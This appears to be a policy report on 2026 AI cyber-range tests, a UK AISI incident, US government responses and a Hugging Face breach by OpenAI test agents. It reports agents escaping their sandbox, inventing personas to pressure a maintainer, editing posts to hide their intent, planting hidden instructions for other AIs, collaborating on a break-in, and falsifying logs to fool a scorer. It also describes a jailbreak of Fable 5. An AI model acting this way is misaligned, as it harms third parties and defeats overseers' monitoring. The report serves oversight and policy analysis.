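| Test | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
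| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because two equally capable models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress.

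The two older ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the new range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

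Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error made AISI's test easier than intended by starting the models further inside the network than planned, though still without login details. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation. However, the models had no human help, and AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a skilled person steering them could improve the results. The test therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could do with these models against a real company.

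### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's testing also caused an incident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cyber evaluation and found that an AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real, public software project.

The evaluation compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

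These figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Mythos 5 therefore accounts for most of the overall rate of 8%. But the runs were not independent, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

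In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a project's volunteer maintainer into accepting its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

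AISI identified several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so this mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

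The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days. AISI's general network monitoring detected it, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself live. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since started to add live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it plans an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. AISI ran the December tests without internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools.

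Whether this was a control incident depends on how one reads "limits set by its operator". The agents did not break out of their test environment, and AISI had set few explicit limits on what they could do online. But the agents tried to score well on a test by deceiving strangers, which nobody at AISI had asked for or wanted.

### What tests without safeguards show

AISI's tests, like CAISI's tests of unprotected models, show a worst case but not how easily a member of the public could cause it. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A criminal using the public version would have to get past those protections without OpenAI noticing.

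Officials still have good reason to ask for such tests, because safeguards may not protect the public for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability and remove its safeguards, starting sometime between March and June 2027. Defenders can use the test to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare.

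Such tests reveal less about agents that act without instruction. AISI cannot say how likely the July behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. The filters might have blocked some of the actions, but the developers and government testers who handle the most capable models routinely run them with filters off.

Clean results also go out of date quickly. When AISI published its first Trends Report, the government stated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. That was accurate for the models and conditions AISI had tried, but the July runs then produced such behaviour.

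### What happens after a warning

So far, AISI's warnings have mostly led to advice. After the April test, the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI-assisted cyberattacks, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported. After the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, take outdated systems offline and practise their response to an attack. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

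The UK plans for emergencies using a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 2023 edition treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing pressure rather than a sudden event, and in 2025 the Cabinet Office moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. The register covers cyberattacks on power, banking and other essential services, and planners prepare for a reasonable worst case of each. An attack by criminals using AI fits those entries well, but an agent that spreads by itself fits less well because planners assume a human attacker.

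The UK has one department lead the response to each kind of emergency. The Cabinet Office coordinates the others, and ministers meet in its crisis committee, COBR, when an emergency is serious enough. The NCSC handles the technical side of major cyberattacks. AISI's parent department knows most about AI, but the Home Office leads on terrorism and the health department on failures in hospitals, so the choice of lead department in an AI emergency could depend on facts that nobody has in the first hours. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them.

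Ministers' broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The Act's definition of an emergency includes serious disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, and to communications, transport or health services. This definition therefore suits an AI emergency better than the American Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use them to order a British data centre to shut down a rogue agent, but they would have no such authority over servers in the United States.

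### The call for an AI bill

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, after spending more than a year on its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The governing Labour Party had promised in its manifesto to ensure the safety of frontier models, but according to evidence published by UK Parliament, the promised bill was late and officials meant it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

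Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued the opposing case in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), saying that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. This makes sense for AI in banks or hospitals, which already have expert regulators. It works less well for an agent that escapes from a developer's own test, since that may happen before the model is used in any regulated industry.

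Burnham's government has emphasised international agreement. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

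Britain's main domestic measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cybersecurity rules, and require them and essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This would help officials learn about victims sooner, but it would not make developers share models with AISI. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a law would give AISI the legal backing it lacks, although developers could respond by delaying the release of models in Britain. It also could not override an American order to keep a model in the United States.

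## The US response to Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

The US government did more than give advice in response to Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026 President Trump asked developers for early access to their most capable models, a shift from his hands-off approach to AI. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary issued an order that took two newer Anthropic models offline for 18 days.

### Anthropic's warning and the first meetings

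Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's makers do not yet know about, so they have no fix ready when an attacker uses it.

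Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could strengthen their defences before such tools spread. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the company restricted access because misuse could severely harm the economy and national security. It expected comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months. OpenAI has since announced models with similar abilities.

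Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement and called the model's capabilities a "step function change", according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. He and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the chief executives of major AI and technology companies about security in the run-up to the release, so the announcement probably did not surprise them. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles also joined meetings with Bessent and Anthropic, and reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach.

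Different offices led the response than earlier plans had proposed. Egan and colleagues had suggested a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council, but the council's cyber staff reportedly had no central part in drafting the response. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office, which has a few dozen staff, led much of the drafting. Treasury, which had done little on AI policy before, took on two of the main jobs.

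The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, whose help it needed. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

### The executive order of 2 June

Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the executive order would have made government vetting of new models mandatory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that by May the draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its release to partners, and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. Trump planned to sign that version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs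 scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

The version he signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had reportedly intervened to delay the earlier version, called the cut "a game changer". He said developers could now fit the government's review around their other pre-release work without delaying a launch (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

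The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process for new models:

1. Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. These become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
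3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The 30-day review period ends when outside partners get the model. A period tied to public release would not have covered a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to partners.

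The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Sacks also said the process was for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not for every new version, so officials could miss a danger that built up over several small improvements.

The last step gives the government some influence over who gets a powerful tool first. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use that influence against companies they were in conflict with. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes this a realistic worry.

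Developers do not have to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance for new models. The clause applies only to that section, so officials could still require a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department soon did.

### CISA's directives and the other tasks

CISA had 30 days, until 2 July, to issue Binding Operational Directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It was also to expand programmes that provide AI tools for defence, and to help agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure (such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get access to such tools. These could include covered frontier models where appropriate.

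A rural hospital would therefore get an offer of help but no new duties. CISA was also poorly placed to help much. It was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon.

Military and intelligence systems had separate 30-day deadlines. Budget officials were to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws, and the government's personnel office was to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

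Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This covers criminals who direct AI agents to steal data, but would be of little use against an agent that broke into a network without being told to.

The White House finished the framework for sharing models roughly on time. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

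The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September the administration had asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI, so AISI in particular needed an answer to the last question. The benchmark has to stay secret because it could teach attackers what to aim for, but that does not justify hiding the rules on who may see a model.

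Whether CISA issued its directives by 2 July is less clear.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

Choosing the NSA to designate dangerous models was controversial because CAISI already tested them. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. The order makes the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only one of several parties that the lead agencies must consult. BGR found that the department was a late addition, since the May draft had named only the director of NIST.

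The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists, and it knows from its intelligence work what foreign hackers can already do. Testers need to know this to judge whether a model would make those hackers more dangerous. The NSA's AI Security Center was already working with CAISI on evaluations.

The objections concern the NSA's other work and its secrecy. The agency's director also leads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, so the person who decides whether a model is dangerous also commands units that may want to use it. When the White House allows it, CAISI can publish comparisons that companies and foreign governments can check, while an intelligence agency usually keeps its results secret.

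The NSA's deputy director would not say in August which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). This makes it hard to judge how well the programme works, because even with an excellent benchmark, the NSA could miss the most dangerous model if its developer does not take part.

The NSA is a sensible choice to set the cyber threshold, because doing so depends on secret knowledge. The case for using the NSA is much weaker for other risks. If the next sudden advance is in biology, the Energy Department's national laboratories would be better placed than the NSA to run classified tests, and CAISI already coordinates with them through its TRAINS Taskforce.

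### The national security memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced an earlier memorandum on the same subject. The new memorandum is mainly meant to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but it also includes several security tasks.

| Task | Lead officials | Deadline |
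|---|---|---|
| Rules for using AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office | 3 September |
| Roadmap for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser, White House budget office | 3 September |
| Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from theft and copying | Defense, Energy, national intelligence, NSA | 3 October |
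| Joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices | Defense, national intelligence, NSA | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing AI systems | Defense through the NSA, national intelligence | 3 October |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel office | 3 October |

The partnerships could include sharing intelligence on threats, helping companies vet staff, protecting data centres and running joint red-team exercises. One of their targets is malicious distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Defense Department also had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and agencies had 120 days to speed up purchases of the most advanced models.

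Outsiders cannot easily tell which tasks agencies finished on time, because the strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication, and the memorandum has a classified annex. The test range depends on funding from Congress. Ondrejka (2026) worried in August, in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, that the range might end up as "another study". His company sells planning software to military commands and has a commercial interest in such a range.

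The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term anywhere else in its public text. The definition covers recovery from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction. Responders could not be sure that it covered an AI agent breaking into someone else's network, because the agent's system might have no degraded performance or lost data.

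Another provision could make such an incident harder to handle. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its tools during a war. But if an agent misbehaved on a government network, its developer might be the first to notice and would need approval to stop it. Agencies could agree in advance on who can give that approval at any hour.

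### The restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted foreign access to both. Fable 5 was a widely available model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 was a more advanced model focused on cybersecurity.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). The rule applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

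The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

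Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it conceded that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, the government would have to withdraw almost every model. Officials needed to show that this jailbreak gave attackers something new, and the letter contained no evidence that it did.

#### The legal basis

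Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, Commerce's export control office, tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions as the letter's legal basis. One is a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

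The regulation names certain countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for the claimed military intelligence risk, but found no precedent for using such a risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS has held that potential access is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

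The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model ultimately amounts to release, because users can extract the model's abilities through distillation. But according to the essay, programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The argument against the letter is weaker for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights probably count as technology.

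President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule might have provided a clearer basis. It would have created an export category for model weights, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department about the letter within a week. In their own letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they described the restriction as an apparently significant new use of export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the restriction, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

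#### How it ended

Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic announced that it would restore access to Fable 5 the next day. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. These tasks resemble the request that had reportedly caused the alarm, so the restriction may have led Anthropic to make a safety concession, one that made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers.

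The withdrawal left open whether the government can do this again. Developers now have a reason to take part in the voluntary framework, because they know the Commerce Department may be willing to stop a model by other means. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

### Gold Eagle and the promised information-sharing centre

Trump's order also gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several teams may report the same flaw or scan the same program. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws were real, and decide which to fix first.

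The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. Work may have started earlier, because the White House said Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking reports. Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it in voluntary collaboration with companies. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* inferred from Treasury's statements that banks and other financial institutions might come first.

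In August CISA and Treasury launched a software tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that reports meeting the government's standards then become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing system for privately telling software makers about flaws before the public learns of them. The administration had not explained at Gold Eagle's launch how it would work with CISA's other programmes, and the link to VINCE partly answered that question.

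The administration had also not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The lack of a data protection plan is serious, because a list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power grids would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it. Gold Eagle also cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. Its core legal protections for companies that share information came from a 2015 law, and Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026.

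Gold Eagle overlaps with the AI-ISAC, the information-sharing centre that the AI Action Plan promised in July 2025, but does not replace it. Gold Eagle deals with flaws, many of them found by AI, in all kinds of software. The AI-ISAC was meant to share warnings about threats to AI security. For example, a developer might tell its rivals that someone was trying to steal model weights, or that a new kind of hidden instruction was diverting AI agents. Such threats may not involve a software flaw that a patch could fix.

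Neither the June order nor the public text of NSPM-11 mentions the AI-ISAC, and it is unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security has opened it. Some of the older centres have joined Gold Eagle. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, will pass on relevant information to its members, according to its article *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. An AI-ISAC could pass on relevant information to AI developers in the same way.

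### How quickly the government moved

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bessent meets the heads of the largest banks | Same day as Anthropic's announcement |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Less than nine weeks after the announcement |
| 12 June | Lutnick restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 10 days after the order |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the restriction | 18 days after imposing it |
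| 14 July | White House launches Gold Eagle | 42 days after the order |
| 3 August | Official confirms that the sharing framework is complete | 62 days after the order |

Nine weeks is far less than a federal regulation usually takes. An executive order is quicker partly because it needs no public consultation or vote in Congress. This order also created no duties for companies, which made it easier to agree on.

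During those weeks, Anthropic's decision to limit access did more to protect the public than any federal measure. If another developer had released a similar model to everyone in April, officials would have had no process designed to handle it. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could spread in as little as six months, or by October. Gold Eagle started in July, so on that estimate defenders had about three months to use it.

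The export restriction was the fastest measure that bound a company, largely because officials skipped checks. They did not review it across agencies or give Anthropic detailed evidence, and they cut off far more people than Commerce's letter named. Neither Anthropic nor the public could tell whether officials had used their power well. An official facing a truly dangerous model might have to act within 90 minutes, but a technical review could follow within a few days, with the developer able to see the evidence and reply. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

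## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

President Trump's June order set up early access to models that developers were about to share with outside partners. Less than six weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and most of them ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

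### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof that the attack worked. As testers routinely do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, though they could still download software packages through an internal server.

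According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet, and they also began using the server to leave messages for one another.

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that gave them access to Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one machine, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)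 reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. By 26 May, agents in an earlier training run had got onto the internet through the package server, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

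On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had regained internet access.

Each time, OpenAI dealt with a technical fault and let the testing continue. The managers in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It believes the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no outside body has confirmed this.

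Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that agents used Hugging Face credentials in May, but said it had no evidence linking this to the July attack.

### Who noticed first, and who told whom

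| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an internal investigation |
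| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, flagged it. OpenAI detected the break-in nine days after it started, and 12 days after the agents first accessed the internet. It then notified Hugging Face in less than a day.

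OpenAI discovered its link to the break-in while investigating an alert about its own cloud systems, which the agents were attacking six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face might have made the same connection from its own investigation, which had turned up the address of OpenAI's package server.

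The government's part is much less clear. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. Sources told Reuters the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed its agents' role (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times). The FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

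OpenAI told reporters that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. One person familiar with the matter said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither named an agency or gave a date, so it is not known how long OpenAI took to notify the federal government. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, outside researchers and the affected companies, but no federal agency.

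There appears to be no public account of what CISA and CAISI did, if anything. Under the 2016 response plan, CISA would help the victim while the FBI pursued the attacker, but neither has said whether it did so here. CAISI was the natural body to examine the models, but officials had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments, so the lack of a published assessment does not mean that it did nothing.

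The federal incident-reporting law of 2022 did not yet require either company to tell CISA. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still finalising the rule that would bring the requirement into force in September. It is also unclear whether the FBI had a crime to pursue after 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had not said whether it would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not believe OpenAI had acted maliciously.

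### What the outside researchers found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the resulting report, is the source of the best-known figures about the incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public with more safeguards.

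A few agents acted as coordinators. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents agreed to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined mainly because they expected it to help the group.

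When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face, and it gave a similar explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without completing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

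How to prevent a repeat depends on what the agents were looking for. If they were only after test answers, keeping those answers off the internet would remove much of the reason for a break-in. But if they were looking for any clue about how developers score tests, they might attack any company that stores records of such tests.

The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own commands. The researchers found small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but investigators depend on the same records.

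#### How independent the findings are

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they used free access to its models worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. It could also remove non-public information from their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

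| Finding | Did outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | Yes, using records that OpenAI supplied |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Yes, using the same records |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | Yes, the victim's own investigation matched OpenAI's |
| OpenAI staff missed earlier warnings, and agents attacked OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July | No, this was outside the researchers' remit |
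| Safeguards used in public products would have made such attacks far less likely | No, OpenAI ran the experiments itself |

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but it has not published CrowdStrike's work or specified which findings it covered.

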